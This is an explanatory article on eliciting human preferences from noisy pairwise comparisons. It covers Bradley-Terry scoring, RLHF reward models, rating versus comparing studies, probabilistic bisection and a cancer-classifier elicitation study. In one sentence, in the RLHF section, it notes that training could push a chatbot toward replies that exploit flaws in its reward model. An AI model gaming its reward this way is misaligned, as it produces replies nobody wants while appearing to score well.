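# Eliciting Human Preferences for AI Alignment with Noisy Pairwise Comparisons

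## Pairwise comparisons, noisy answers and binary search

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they want. AI developers need it for alignment, the work of making a system behave as people want, because no one has managed to write down in full what makes an answer helpful or a summary good. They usually ask for pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called an annotator, sees two candidates, such as two chatbot replies to the same request, and picks the better one. The answers are noisy because annotators misread, hesitate between replies of nearly equal merit, and might pick differently on another day. Some researchers collect many comparisons and average out the noise. Others use each answer to choose the next question, which saves a lot of effort, but a single mistake can then misdirect the questions that follow.

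### From choices to scores

The record of each comparison contains the prompt, the response the annotator chose and the one they rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that reply. The record does not show how strongly they preferred it, or whether they chose it for the correct name or the caveat.

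To get more out of such records, statisticians suppose that every candidate has a hidden score and that chance interferes with the choice. In a random utility model, the annotator picks the candidate whose value plus a random error is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, set out two common versions. Thurstone's model draws the error from a bell curve. The Bradley-Terry model, which most work on language models uses, makes the chance of a choice a logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

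P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the annotator picks A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 in A's favor gives 95%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so only the difference between scores matters.

A computer fits the model by searching for the scores that would make the recorded choices most probable. If A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 1. If B beat a third candidate C equally often, the gap from A to C is about 2, and the model predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Such predictions reduce the number of comparisons needed, but they rest on the method's main assumption, that gaps add up in this way, which may not hold for real people's choices. Shah and colleagues add that the comparisons must link all the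 candidates, directly or through others, or the scores of separate groups have no common scale.

A chatbot can produce too many different replies for developers to fit a score to each, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they train a reward model to score them. As Liu and colleagues describe it, developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to adjust it until the replies that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. A penalty grows as the chatbot departs from its starting version. Without it, training could push the chatbot towards replies that exploit flaws in the reward model and that nobody likes.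 Direct preference optimization, a newer method, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. In both methods, flaws in the comparisons carry over into the finished chatbot.

### Is comparing more reliable than rating?

An annotator could simply give each reply a mark out of five. The common reason for not asking is that people find it easier to compare than to rate, and do it more consistently. (Liu and colleagues make a weaker claim, that comparing two replies is easier than writing an ideal one, which few would dispute.)

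Shah and colleagues had good evidence for the stronger claim. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task, and randomly assigned each person to give numbers or to compare. They then turned the numbers into comparisons. For distances between cities, people who compared were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for people who gave numbers. For areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. Comparing was also faster in every task. But judging a chatbot's reply looks more like the two tasks that had no right answer than like estimating a distance. For those two, the researchers could only count how often people disagreed, which was 29% when comparing and 31% when giving numbers for advertising taglines, and 22% and 27% for the relevance of search results.

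Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the claim on chatbot replies. They drew 720 items, each a conversation with two possible replies, from a dialogue dataset published by the AI developer Anthropic. Half the items were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The annotators were 33 computer science graduate students, who had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions to judge "quality". They volunteered, and their grades did not depend on taking part or on agreeing with one another. Two students judged each item in both formats, at different times and with the items in a new order. In one format they rated single replies from 1 to 5. In the other they chose A, B or neither and marked the preference as slight or strong. To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev derived a choice from each student's two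 ratings.

| Agreement between two annotators | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Same choice, or at least one chose neither | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for the choice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement; the weighted form counts large disagreements more heavily. Comparing did better than rating on two rows and worse on the other two. The second row implies that the students directly contradicted each other on 19% of items when they compared and on 14% when they rated. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preferences are easier or less ambiguous to annotate. Vague instructions may well have lowered agreement, but they applied to both formats, so they do not obviously explain why comparing showed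 no consistent advantage.

The formats also gave different answers. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students' ratings matched their own comparisons in 60% of cases. An earlier paper, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found a match in only about 41% of 500 human comparisons, but most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a choice in the other. Reversals, with A ahead on ratings and B ahead in the comparison, made up 14% of cases in that paper and 12% in Dsouza and Kovatchev's. Bansal and colleagues also found that the inconsistent pairs were closer in quality, as expected under a random utility model.

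Newer results favour comparing. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal work that a language model had written under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate. When the lawyers compared pieces, they ranked the one meant to be better first 66.9% of the time. When they scored pieces against a detailed checklist, that piece came first 54.2% of the time. Each checklist score took a median of 4.73 minutes, against 1.92 for a comparison. But the better pieces also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge some pairs again with the lengths reversed, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. If that share held for the whole dataset, the 66.9% would shrink to about 56%. A long legal checklist also differs from a mark out of five, so the result may be stronger evidence against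 such checklists than against rating in general.

Two other studies found similar results for pictures. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), annotators worked faster and agreed more when they compared than when they rated. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied experts' aesthetic judgements, gives a plausible reason. A harsh judge and a generous one use the rating scale differently but can still put two pictures in the same order. The experts' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme marks ranged from 10% to 81%.

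The claim holds up fairly well for speed, and for agreement on some kinds of material. For chatbot replies, the advantage in agreement is small or absent, and comparisons remain noisy in any case. Pairs of students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study made the same choice 59% of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' study, a fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, and the lawyers in Yang's study sided with the majority of their colleagues in 66.2% of cases. The measures differ in detail, but people often disagreed in all three studies.

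### Halving the range

Noise matters most when each answer affects which questions come next. Suppose a chatbot has a dial that sets how much its replies favor brevity over detail, from 0 (all detail) to 1 (all brevity), and one user's ideal setting is 0.30. She couldn't name that number, but she can say which of two replies she prefers.

Bisection, or binary search, finds the number from such answers. The investigator generates two replies, one at a setting slightly below the midpoint of the range and one equally far above it, and asks which is better. At the first midpoint, 0.5, the settings might be 0.45 and 0.55. If the user likes a reply less the further its setting is from her ideal, equally in both directions, she picks the one at 0.45. Her ideal must then be below 0.5, so the investigator discards the upper half and repeats the process at the midpoint of what remains. The table shows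 the search over five questions, once with every answer right and once with only the first answer wrong.

| Question | Midpoint (all right) | Range left | Midpoint (first wrong) | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
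| 5 | 0.28125 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 | 0.53125 | 0.5 to 0.53125 |

If every answer is right, the investigator ends with a range 1/32 wide and takes its middle, 0.297, as the estimate. The error is at most 0.016, and five more questions would reduce that maximum to 0.0005. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) extends the idea to possibilities that have no natural order. The investigator asks the question that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly, then drops those that the answer contradicts. Singling out one of N possibilities takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no questions, so five is the fewest that could pick out one of 32 slices of the dial.

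If the user's first answer is wrong, the estimate will be wrong even if she answers every later question correctly. She keeps choosing the more detailed reply, the range narrows towards 0.5 from above, and the investigator reports 0.516. No later question tests a midpoint below 0.5, because the procedure has discarded that half of the range. Four answers in a row in the same direction should raise suspicion, but plain bisection has no step for acting on it.

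If each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. The investigator can improve these odds by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer. The majority is right when all three answers are right (probability 0.512) or exactly two are (0.384), so each step is right with probability 0.896 and all five with probability of about 58%. This takes 15 answers instead of 5. Getting all five steps right more than 95% of the time would take 13 answers per step, or 65 in all.

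Assuming a constant 80% accuracy is also optimistic. As the search closes in on 0.30, the two replies become almost equally far from the user's ideal, which makes it harder for her to choose the better one. Suppose that her liking falls with the square of the distance from the ideal, that her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that she gets the first question right 80% of the time. She then gets the fourth and fifth questions right only 52% and 53% of the time, and the chance of five right answers drops to about 8%. Fortunately, later errors matter less. A wrong fifth answer moves the final estimate only to 0.266, whereas a wrong first answer moves it past 0.5.

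Questions whose two answers are almost equally likely are still worth asking. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, measures how informative an answer is with the standard formula p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two answers. This peaks at 0.25 when the odds are even and falls to 0.09 at nine to one. The problem with plain bisection is that it treats the answer to a close question as certain.

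In Nowak's analysis, the number of repeats needed to guarantee a given reliability grows with the inverse square of the annotator's margin over chance, so an annotator who is right 60% of the time must be asked nine times as often as one who is right 80% of the time. The analysis also assumes that repeated answers are independent. But a user who remembers her last answer will probably give it again, even if it was wrong, and different users may have different ideals. Probabilistic bisection, which *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (2024) applies to noisy comparisons, keeps a probability for every value, so it never discards half the range outright.

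Anyone who elicits preferences through comparisons, for one user's dial or for a dataset with thousands of annotators, has to settle four practical questions:

1. Where do the candidates come from? The dial could produce a reply at any setting. A real model may offer two replies that hardly differ, or that differ in accuracy as well as length.
2. What happens to inconsistent answers? An investigator can repeat the question, take a vote, build the noise into the model or throw the item out. The right choice depends on whether one person wavered or two people want different things.
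3. When does collection stop? Five questions were enough for an error of at most 0.016 only because every answer was right. With noisy answers the investigator needs a stopping rule that allows for mistakes, and should fix it before seeing the data.
4. How does anyone check the result? The example supplied the true value, 0.30. With a real person nobody has it, and the nearest substitute is to predict her choices on comparisons that played no part in the estimate.

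## Probabilistic bisection and the dot-counting experiment

After each answer, probabilistic bisection shifts probability towards the side the answer favors but never rules out the other side, so later answers can correct an early mistake. Horstein introduced the method in *Sequential Transmission Using Noiseless Feedback* (1963) to send messages over an unreliable channel. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) extended it to questions that become harder to answer near the target. Junyu Cao and Mohsen Bayati built on that version in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, which uses people's comparisons to correct a model's coefficients.

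The method suits models with a few interpretable coefficients, such as a formula that predicts demand from price. Cao and Bayati contrast it with RLHF because each answer immediately updates the estimate and determines the next question, without a reward model. The investigator chooses a tolerance ε and a permitted risk δ in advance and wants an estimate within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

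### Spacing the two candidates

For a query at t, the annotator sees two candidates, at t − Δ/2 and t + Δ/2, and her choice indicates on which side of t the target lies. Cao and Bayati call Δ the comparison granularity and keep it constant during a search. They assume that her accuracy follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in value between the candidates divided by a number γ that is smaller for more expert annotators.

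A bad choice of Δ can make the question nearly useless. In one of the paper's examples, the target is 0 and a candidate's value falls with distance from it but levels off far away. With the query at 1 and γ at 0.1, a spacing of 0.1 puts the candidates at 0.95 and 1.05, which are almost the same, so the annotator is right only 55% of the time. A spacing of 2 puts them at 0 and 2, and she is right 98% of the time. A spacing of 20 puts them at −9 and 11, both so bad that she hardly cares which is worse, and her accuracy drops to about 50%.

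If value falls in proportion to distance and never levels off, wide spacing doesn't cause this harm. The gap equals the spacing when both candidates lie on the same side of the target. When the target lies between them, the gap is twice the distance from the query to the target, so no choice of spacing keeps accuracy from falling near the target.

### Moving the query point

Suppose for now that the investigator has a verdict, "higher" or "lower", that is right with probability at least p = 0.8. Cao and Bayati call the next step a horizontal move. The investigator multiplies the probability density on the favored side by 2p = 1.6 and the density on the other side by 2(1 − p) = 0.4, then queries the new median, the point with half the probability on each side.

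On a dial from 0 to 1 with every setting equally likely at the start, the first query is at 0.5. After the verdict "higher", the lower half of the dial has probability 0.2 and the upper half 0.8. Half the probability must lie below the new median, which means the 0.2 in the lower half plus 0.3 from the upper half, where the density is 1.6. Since 0.3/1.6 = 0.1875, the next query is at 0.5 + 0.1875 = 0.6875. If the verdict there is "lower", the probability becomes 0.32 between 0 and 0.5 and 0.48 between 0.5 and 0.6875, so the median moves to 0.570.

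The table continues this search. The user's ideal is 0.30, so the first verdict is wrong, and all the later ones are right.

| Query | Verdict | Correct? | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | higher | no | 0.6875 |
| 0.6875 | lower | yes | 0.570 |
| 0.570 | lower | yes | 0.488 |
| 0.488 | lower | yes | 0.305 |
| 0.305 | lower | yes | 0.191 |
| 0.191 | higher | yes | 0.262 |
| 0.262 | higher | yes | 0.312 |

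By the fourth query the search has returned below 0.5, which plain bisection could never do after the same mistake. It then overshoots and comes back. The caution does little harm in this example when every verdict is right. After five correct verdicts the median is 0.286, compared with an estimate of 0.297 from plain bisection.

Frazier and colleagues proved that the median converges to the target exponentially fast in the number of verdicts. Their proof requires every verdict to be more accurate than the p used in the update, and a single answer from a person can't be that accurate near the target. If she is right 52% of the time there, three answers in a row will all be wrong about 11% of the time. An investigator who updates with p = 0.8 would treat those three answers as 64-to-1 evidence for the wrong side.

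### Repeating a question until the lead is safe

The remedy is to put the same comparison again and again until the answers support a reliable verdict. Cao and Bayati call these repeats vertical moves. Each answer counts +1 if it favors the upper candidate and −1 if it favors the lower one. After m answers, the investigator stops if the running total is at least h_m in either direction, where

h_m = √(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln η))

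The verdict is wrong with probability at most η/2, where the investigator chooses η. With η = 0.1 the risk is at most 5%, so p = 0.8 is a safe value for the update. The threshold is 9.1 after nine answers, so nine unanimous answers fall short, but it is 9.7 after ten, so ten unanimous answers are enough. If answers are 75% accurate, the total grows by half a point per answer on average and meets the threshold at about 25 after 50 answers. The number of answers needed rises steeply as accuracy falls, to about 420 at 60% and 2,000 at 55%.

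When an annotator has no preference, her running total fluctuates randomly, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of m. The total would eventually cross any fixed multiple of that square root by chance, so the threshold includes a logarithm that makes it grow just fast enough to keep the chance of ever crossing it to at most 10% when η = 0.1. If she has a real preference, however slight, her total grows in proportion to m and eventually crosses the threshold. Statisticians call this a test of power one because it detects any real preference with probability one if the investigator can wait.

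That guarantee requires many answers. An investigator who knew that accuracy was 75% could ask nine times, take the majority, and be right 95% of the time. Asking in sequence and stopping as soon as one candidate is three answers ahead would be right 96% of the time and take only 5.6 answers on average. The power-one test takes about 50 because it assumes no minimum accuracy. At 75% accuracy its chance of a wrong verdict is below 1 in 59,000, so most of those answers add more reliability than the investigator wanted. But if accuracy is 55%, the majority of nine answers is right only 62% of the time, and the investigator might not be able to tell from those answers that accuracy is so low.

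A compromise is to stop early when the answers are clear and at a fixed maximum when they are not. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) uses such a rule to find the best of many items. The investigator chooses the smallest margin over 50% that matters, and this determines the maximum. For a margin of ten percentage points and a 5% risk, the maximum is about 185 answers. The test ends after 14 answers if they are unanimous, and after about 50 if they are 75% accurate. At the maximum, the investigator picks whichever candidate has won more often. This is sensible when picking the slightly worse of two almost equal items does little harm.

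### When the search stops

Cao and Bayati also set a maximum for each test, but they interpret it differently. If the running total reaches the maximum without crossing the threshold, the search ends and the investigator reports the current query point as the estimate. Otherwise, the search ends after a fixed number of horizontal moves, K, and the investigator reports the final median.

The maximum solves a practical problem in Frazier and colleagues' method. If a query lands exactly on the target, the annotator is indifferent and the test will probably never end. They note that nobody can detect this in finite time, and assume it never happens. But a query very close to the target is nearly as bad, and an investigator who only needs to locate the target within some tolerance doesn't need to know which side of it such a query is on.

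But evenly split answers may mean either that the query is close to the target or that both candidates are so far away that the annotator can't tell them apart. The second explanation is quite possible early in a search, so one version of Cao and Bayati's proof lets split answers end the search only after enough horizontal moves that the query is probably near the target. A later version drops this wait and instead lengthens the maximum enough to detect the annotator's weakest preference anywhere outside the neighborhood of the target.

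Suppose that, under the later rule, the search allows 20 query points, δ is 5%, and the annotator is right at least 55% of the time whenever the query lies outside the tolerance. The maximum is then about 9,100 answers per query point. At 55% accuracy the total would normally cross after about 2,000 answers, so a total that hasn't crossed after 9,100 is strong evidence that the query is within the tolerance. An investigator doesn't know the 55% in advance, however, and the formula for K also contains several rate constants to which Cao and Bayati assign no values. Their rules establish that a stopping point exists, but an investigator would need a pilot study and a good deal of guesswork to set it.

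The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on how quickly the annotator's accuracy decays near the target. Cao and Bayati describe this decay with an exponent κ between 0 and 1. Close to the target, the gap in value between the candidates is at least a constant times the distance to the target raised to the power κ. As in Nowak's analysis, the number of repeats grows with the inverse square of the annotator's margin over chance, and that margin is of order ε^κ when the distance to the target equals the tolerance ε. The total number of comparisons is therefore of order ε^(−2κ), up to logarithmic factors.

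| κ | Cost when tolerance halves | Cost when tolerance falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about the same | about the same |
| 0.328 | 1.6 times | 4.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 100 times |

At κ = 0, accuracy stays clearly above 50% right up to the target, and the search needs almost as few comparisons as bisection without noise. At κ = 1, the search loses that advantage. Yet κ = 1 follows from the simple assumption that value falls in proportion to distance, which is Cao and Bayati's leading example.

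The result of Frazier and colleagues is similar. Their method queries few points but repeats the query at each one many times, and its error shrinks only slightly more slowly than 1/√T, where T is the total number of answers. Stochastic approximation, an older method that moves an estimate up or down in smaller and smaller steps, achieves 1/√T. Frazier and colleagues still see reasons to prefer bisection, because it gives the investigator a picture of where the target probably lies and has no step sizes to tune.

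### Comparing predictions instead of coefficients

So far the annotator has judged parameter values directly, but few people could say whether a coefficient of 0.4 or 0.6 is better in a formula for heart risk. Cao and Bayati therefore have the annotator compare what two versions of a model predict for a single case. In their example, a car manufacturer wants to know what buyers would pay for electric vehicles. A manager sees the specification of one car, with a 300-mile range and a 25-minute charge, and judges whether $52,000 or $41,000 is the more plausible price. The better prediction is the one closer to that car's true value.

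If a case depends on only one coefficient, the investigator can search for that coefficient alone. Real datasets may contain no such case, so the investigator picks several that together involve every coefficient and works through them in order. Suppose a model has two coefficients, a and b, and predicts a + b for one case and a for another. If the first search gives 5 and the second gives 2, then a is 2 and b is 3. Cao and Bayati do the same for larger models with the standard Gram-Schmidt process, which separates each new case into what the earlier ones have already determined and what it adds. Errors from the searches can add up, so if each is off by up to 0.1, b could be off by 0.2.

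A model may start with thousands of possible coefficients, too many to search one at a time. Cao and Bayati first narrow them down using ordinary labels, such as recorded sales or people's own estimates. They fit the labels with lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, then use comparisons to refine the s coefficients that remain. Training on labels alone takes on the order of σ²s/ε² labels, where σ is the typical error in a label. Refinement takes on the order of s^(1+κ)/ε^(2κ) comparisons. Comparisons are therefore preferable when labels are very noisy, when few coefficients matter, or when κ is low.

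Simulations with 100 coefficients, ten of them nonzero, followed this pattern. Cao and Bayati gave both methods the same total number of answers. With σ = 1, the method with comparisons had the smaller error in more than half of the runs only when κ was below about 0.2. With σ = 5, it did so for κ up to about 0.65. The case for the method therefore depends on κ for real people.

### Counting dots on Mechanical Turk

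To estimate it, Cao and Bayati showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk squares filled with dots. One group typed in an estimate of the number of dots. The other group saw the same squares with two numbers and were asked which was closer to the true count. For a square with 32 dots, the options were 55 and 35, which should be an easy choice. For a square with 36 dots, they were 45 and 25, which should be harder because they are off by 9 and 11. The study had 50 tasks and produced 500 data points.

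Cao and Bayati then fitted a curve to the choices. If r is the distance from the midpoint of the two options to the true number, the curve is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λr^κ))

where λ (lambda) sets how fast accuracy rises with distance. They repeated the fit on 500 random redraws of the data and took the averages, which were 0.328 for κ and 0.132 for λ. The typical error σ of the typed estimates was 29.7.

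The units of these numbers are unclear. The instructions asked for a whole number of dots, but Cao and Bayati mention a "percentage of total area" when describing how they estimated σ, and they also state the tolerances in their simulations as percentages. If σ is in dots, people who looked at squares with 30 or 40 dots were typically off by about 30. That is a poor performance, though possible on a platform where some workers type anything to get paid.

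λ has no meaning without the units. The table shows the accuracy that the fitted curve implies under two readings of the units, and roughly how many answers one power-one test would need with η = 0.1.

| Distance from midpoint to true value | Implied accuracy | Answers for one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dot | 53.3% | 5,000 |
| 13 dots | 57.6% | 780 |
| 50 dots | 61.7% | 290 |
| 0.3 percentage points | 52.2% | 11,800 |
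| 4.3 percentage points | 55.3% | 1,700 |

The row for 13 dots corresponds to the square with 32 dots and the options 55 and 35. Anyone who looked carefully would surely pick 35, yet the fitted curve predicts that people are right only 58% of the time. A single test of that question would take more answers than the whole study collected. If the distances were entered as fractions instead, with 0.3% as 0.003, a single test would take about 310,000 answers.

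By the same figures, typed estimates are often more accurate than choices. If the estimates are normally distributed around the truth with σ = 29.7 dots, an estimate falls on the correct side of a midpoint 13 dots from the truth 67% of the time, compared with 58% for a direct choice. Choices are more accurate only when the midpoint is within about four dots of the truth. The low κ therefore helps only with very fine distinctions, and λ is so small that even there people do little better than chance.

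The estimates are also rough. The reported variances imply standard deviations of about 0.25 for κ and 0.08 for λ, so within two standard deviations of the average, κ could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.8. At 0, a tenfold gain in precision takes almost no extra comparisons, and at 0.8 it takes about 40 times as many. Computing accuracy from the average κ and λ can also misstate the average accuracy, so the table is only a guide. The design may also have lowered the estimate of κ. In both squares described above, the options were 20 dots apart. If people judge each option by its distance from the truth, the difference in value between the options grows steadily until their midpoint is 10 dots from the truth, then stays at 20. A single power curve fitted across that bend would tend to give a κ below 1 even if κ were 1 near the truth.

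Cao and Bayati put the fitted values into a simulation and ran it 100 times at each tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.3%, the median error of their two-stage method was about 16% of the error from supervised learning alone, meaning training on labels only. At 4.3% it was about 45%. The direction makes sense, because comparisons with a low κ gain most over labels when the investigator wants great precision. But nobody ran the search with people. Cao and Bayati explain that each question would have depended on earlier answers, which is awkward to arrange on Mechanical Turk, and that the answers would have cost too much. The simulated annotators followed the fitted curve exactly and never got bored, which is a lot to ask of someone facing the same pair for the thousandth time. (A separate study, on cancer classifiers, did run a bisection live, with ten people.)

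The later version of the paper also tests the method on real data, predicting which Kickstarter campaigns succeed, with about 9,800 possible coefficients. Under a fixed budget, replacing some labels with comparisons improved accuracy on test data when labels were scarce, but reduced it as labels accumulated. An RLHF-style preference model fitted to the same comparisons never did as well as the adaptive search. This test is better evidence for the search procedure than the dot-counting experiment, but we can learn little from it about human noise because simulated evaluators and language models made the comparisons.

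### Memory, disagreement and bias

An investigator can count the dots in a square and mark each answer right or wrong, but a user's ideal balance of brevity and detail is defined only as the point where she is indifferent between slightly more detail and slightly less. The proofs assume a fixed target, so they no longer apply if her ideal changes while she answers.

Like Nowak's analysis, they assume that repeated answers are independent. Suppose a user whose first answer is right 75% of the time remembers it and gives it again whenever the same pair appears. Ten identical answers cross the threshold, and the investigator records a verdict with a stated error risk of at most 5%. The real risk is 25%, because the ten answers contain no more information than one. Researchers can measure how consistently people repeat themselves. The investigator could hide the repetition by writing new replies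 at the same two settings, but then the wording would vary along with the setting.

Asking a different person each time removes the problem of memory but changes what the search measures. If everyone answers without error, the verdict at each query goes to the side where most people's ideals lie, so the search moves toward the median ideal. For three people with ideals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, it settles near 0.3, and it would do the same if the third person's ideal were 0.5. The median may be a fair compromise, but the search no longer measures any particular person's preference. The result is worse if half the people want 0.1 and half want 0.9, because the answers at the first query, 0.5, split evenly. The total will probably reach the maximum without crossing, and the investigator would then report 0.5, which nobody wants, as close enough under the later stopping rule.

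Bias is harder to average away. Cao and Bayati write that their model can accommodate bias by adding a term to each candidate's value, and that this term may differ from person to person. Their formula for accuracy would still exceed one half whenever the candidates differ in value, but only because they define the term to be the same for both candidates, so it cancels out. People who collect comparisons worry about biases that favor one candidate over the other, such as the tendency of lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study to prefer longer documents.

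In the earlier example of a square with 36 dots and the options 45 and 25, the larger number is closer by 2 dots. If people lean towards smaller numbers by an amount worth 5 dots, the smaller number seems closer by 3, so they choose it more than half the time and accuracy falls below one half. The investigator's search then moves towards 33.5 dots, where the lean and the real difference balance, instead of 36. Further repeats only make the investigator more confident in the wrong direction.

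If people favor whatever appears on the left of the screen, the investigator can randomize the candidates' positions. The better candidate then wins more than half the time overall, however strong the bias, although a strong bias makes the test much longer. Randomization can't help when the bias affects the quantity that the search adjusts. An annotator who picks longer replies because they look more thorough will push a search over the brevity dial towards detail, and her answers alone can't show whether she wants the detail or is only impressed by the length.

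## Ten people choosing between cancer classifiers by binary search

Cao and Bayati did not test their search with people. Hiranandani tested a simpler one live with ten people in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021). They chose between classifiers, programs that sort patients into those with and without cancer, and a computer inferred from their choices how each person weighed missed cancers against false alarms. Hiranandani and three colleagues had introduced this approach, called metric elicitation, in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018). A metric is a formula that scores a classifier. A doctor may be unable to write down the formula that matches her judgement, but if it can be inferred from her choices, developers can train classifiers to score well on it.

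### Missed cancers and false alarms

A confusion matrix counts a classifier's decisions in four groups. True positives are cancers the classifier detects, and false negatives are cancers it misses. True negatives are healthy patients it clears, and false positives, or false alarms, are healthy patients it flags. Suppose 35 of 100 patients have cancer. Classifier A misses 2 cancers and raises 5 false alarms, so it has 33 true positives and 60 true negatives. Classifier B misses 1 cancer but raises 12 false alarms.

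Hiranandani assumes that each person judges classifiers by a linear metric,

score = a₀ × true negatives + a₁ × true positives

where the two weights are not negative and add up to 1. With a₀ = 0.125 and a₁ = 0.875, a missed cancer costs as much as seven false alarms, because 0.875/0.125 = 7. Someone with these weights is indifferent between A and B, since B avoids one missed cancer at the price of seven more false alarms. A person who prefers A must put the ratio below 7, and a person who prefers B must put it above 7.

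The search only has to find one number per person. The classifier estimates each patient's probability of cancer and flags everyone at or above a threshold. Flagging a patient whose probability is p risks a false alarm, with an expected loss of a₀(1 − p). Clearing the same patient risks a missed cancer, with an expected loss of a₁p. These losses are equal when p = a₀, so the best threshold is a₀, the weight on true negatives. A person with a₀ = 0.125 should want the classifier to flag anyone with at least a 12.5% chance of cancer. Finding her metric therefore means finding her preferred threshold between 0 and 1, much like finding a setting on the brevity dial.

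### Five halvings

The candidates came from a public dataset of 699 breast tumors, about 35% of them malignant. Hiranandani fitted a standard statistical model to half the cases, applied 10,001 thresholds to the other half and computed a confusion matrix for each. With only about 350 test cases, many neighboring thresholds gave identical results, so the plotted results formed a staircase. Two candidates on the same step look the same to an annotator, and the steps can make even a consistent person's answers appear out of order. Hiranandani therefore fitted a smooth curve through the staircase and drew the candidates from it. The thesis states that some classifier can achieve every point on the curve. A best-fitting curve doesn't guarantee that, but people can still express preferences about hypothetical classifiers.

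Before the search, the annotators answered practice questions about pairs of confusion matrices, such as how many patients with cancer a system had labeled low risk. In the last practice question, one system was worse on both kinds of error, so there was a right answer. The search then began. Along the curve, a person's score rises up to her best threshold and falls after it, so if she prefers a lower threshold to a higher one, her best threshold must be below the higher one. In each round the computer marked the quarter point, midpoint and three-quarter point of the remaining range and put up to three questions:

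1. Is the lower end better than the quarter point? If so, keep the lower half.
2. If not, is the quarter point better than the midpoint? If so, keep the lower half.
3. If not, is the midpoint better than the three-quarter point? If so, keep the middle half, from the quarter point to the three-quarter point. If not, keep the upper half.

The table follows a person whose best threshold is 0.125 and who makes no mistakes.

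| Round | Thresholds compared | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0.25; 0.25 and 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 and 0.125; 0.125 and 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 and 0.063; 0.063 and 0.125; 0.125 and 0.188 | 0.063 to 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.063 and 0.094; 0.094 and 0.125; 0.125 and 0.156 | 0.094 to 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.094 and 0.109; 0.109 and 0.125; 0.125 and 0.141 | 0.109 to 0.141 |

The search stopped when the range was no wider than 0.05, and the middle of that range became the estimate. A range from 0 to 1 is 0.0625 wide after being halved four times and 0.031 after five, so everyone went through five rounds and answered at most 15 questions. The person in the table answers 13. A consistent annotator doesn't need the first question of each round, because the second would lead to the same half. Dropping the first question would reduce the maximum to ten.

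In the thesis, the search starts with an angle between 0 and π/2, about 1.57. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the same study but gives the starting range as 0 to 1. Both ranges take five halvings, since 1.57/32 is 0.049, just inside the tolerance. The published weights are all multiples of 1/64 to within rounding, as a search from 0 to 1 would produce, so the computer almost certainly used that range.

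### The ten sets of weights

After the search, each person compared fifteen more pairs, which Hiranandani drew at random as a held-out check. These pairs followed the search without a break, and nobody told the annotators that they served a different purpose. The match rate is the share of the fifteen choices that the person's elicited metric predicted correctly.

| Person | Weight on true negatives | Weight on true positives | False alarms per missed cancer | Match rate |
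|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 7.0 | 87% |
| S2 | 0.141 | 0.859 | 6.1 | 100% |
| S3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 7.0 | 93% |
| S4 | 0.141 | 0.859 | 6.1 | 100% |
| S5 | 0.328 | 0.672 | 2.0 | 73% |
| S6 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 31 | 87% |
| S7 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 31 | 100% |
| S8 | 0.359 | 0.641 | 1.8 | 87% |
| S9 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 7.0 | 93% |
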